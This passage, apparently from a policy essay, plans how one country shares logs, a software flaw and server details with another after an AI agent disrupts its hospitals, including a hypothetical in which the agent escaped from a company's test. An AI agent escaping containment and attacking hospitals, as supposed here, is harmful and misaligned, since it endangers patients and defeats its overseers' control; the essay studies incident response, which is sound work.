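| 6–24 | Server addresses, times, and a request to save the logs and suspend the accounts | How A traced them, and any spying on B | If B is responsible, it moves the agent | B can no longer claim that it didn't know |
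| 24–48 | The software flaw, once A's hospitals have fixed it | Patient data | B uses the flaw against systems A forgot | Logs may expose B's companies or spies |
| 48–72 | Samples of the agent's commands, and a date for comparing findings | A's estimate of B's guilt | Critics at home call A weak | Whatever B hands over may become evidence |

A should send the same first message, word for word, to all three countries, so that B can't reasonably read it as an accusation. The message also has to reach someone who can act on it. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier can calm each other down, but A's engineers need to be able to speak, at any hour, to someone who can find a server. Participants in RAND's exercises wanted a back channel in place before any crisis, and it would be sensible to include the engineers in it.

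Whether to share the server addresses depends partly on how much A suspects B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A thinks there is a 40% chance that B's government ordered the attack. If B is innocent, B will close the account and save A 18 hospital-days of disruption. If B is guilty, it will move the agent, which will add 6 hospital-days. On average, sharing saves 0.6 × 18 − 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 hospital-days. A should share the addresses unless it is more than 75% sure that B is guilty.

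Telling B about the software flaw carries a different risk. If B ordered the attack, it already knows about the flaw, so A would reveal only how far its investigation has got. The greater danger is that B had no part in this attack but would use the flaw in another. Whether A tells B should therefore depend less on whether it blames B than on how many of A's hospitals have installed the fix. Once enough have, the software's maker could warn all its customers at once, including those in B.

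Suppose one of B's companies admits on the second day that the agent escaped from a test. B then has to decide whether to tell A. An early admission would count in B's favour, but it would also give A material for sanctions and lawsuits. A could promise to use logs from the channel only to stop and explain the incident, much as Annex 13 protects cockpit recordings. B would have reason to doubt this promise, because A's president may not be able to bind A's courts or legislature. A's government could more easily keep a narrower promise not to cite the logs when justifying sanctions, which would leave it free to use anything it finds independently.

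A also has to tell its own public something. It can describe the harm precisely, including whether anyone has died, and admit that it doesn't know whose agent caused it. It shouldn't deny having contacted B, in case news of the contact leaks.

The cause may still be unknown when the 72 hours are up, as it was after Hugging Face's notice in July. A government in that position can announce when it will next report its findings and put off deciding whom to blame until then.
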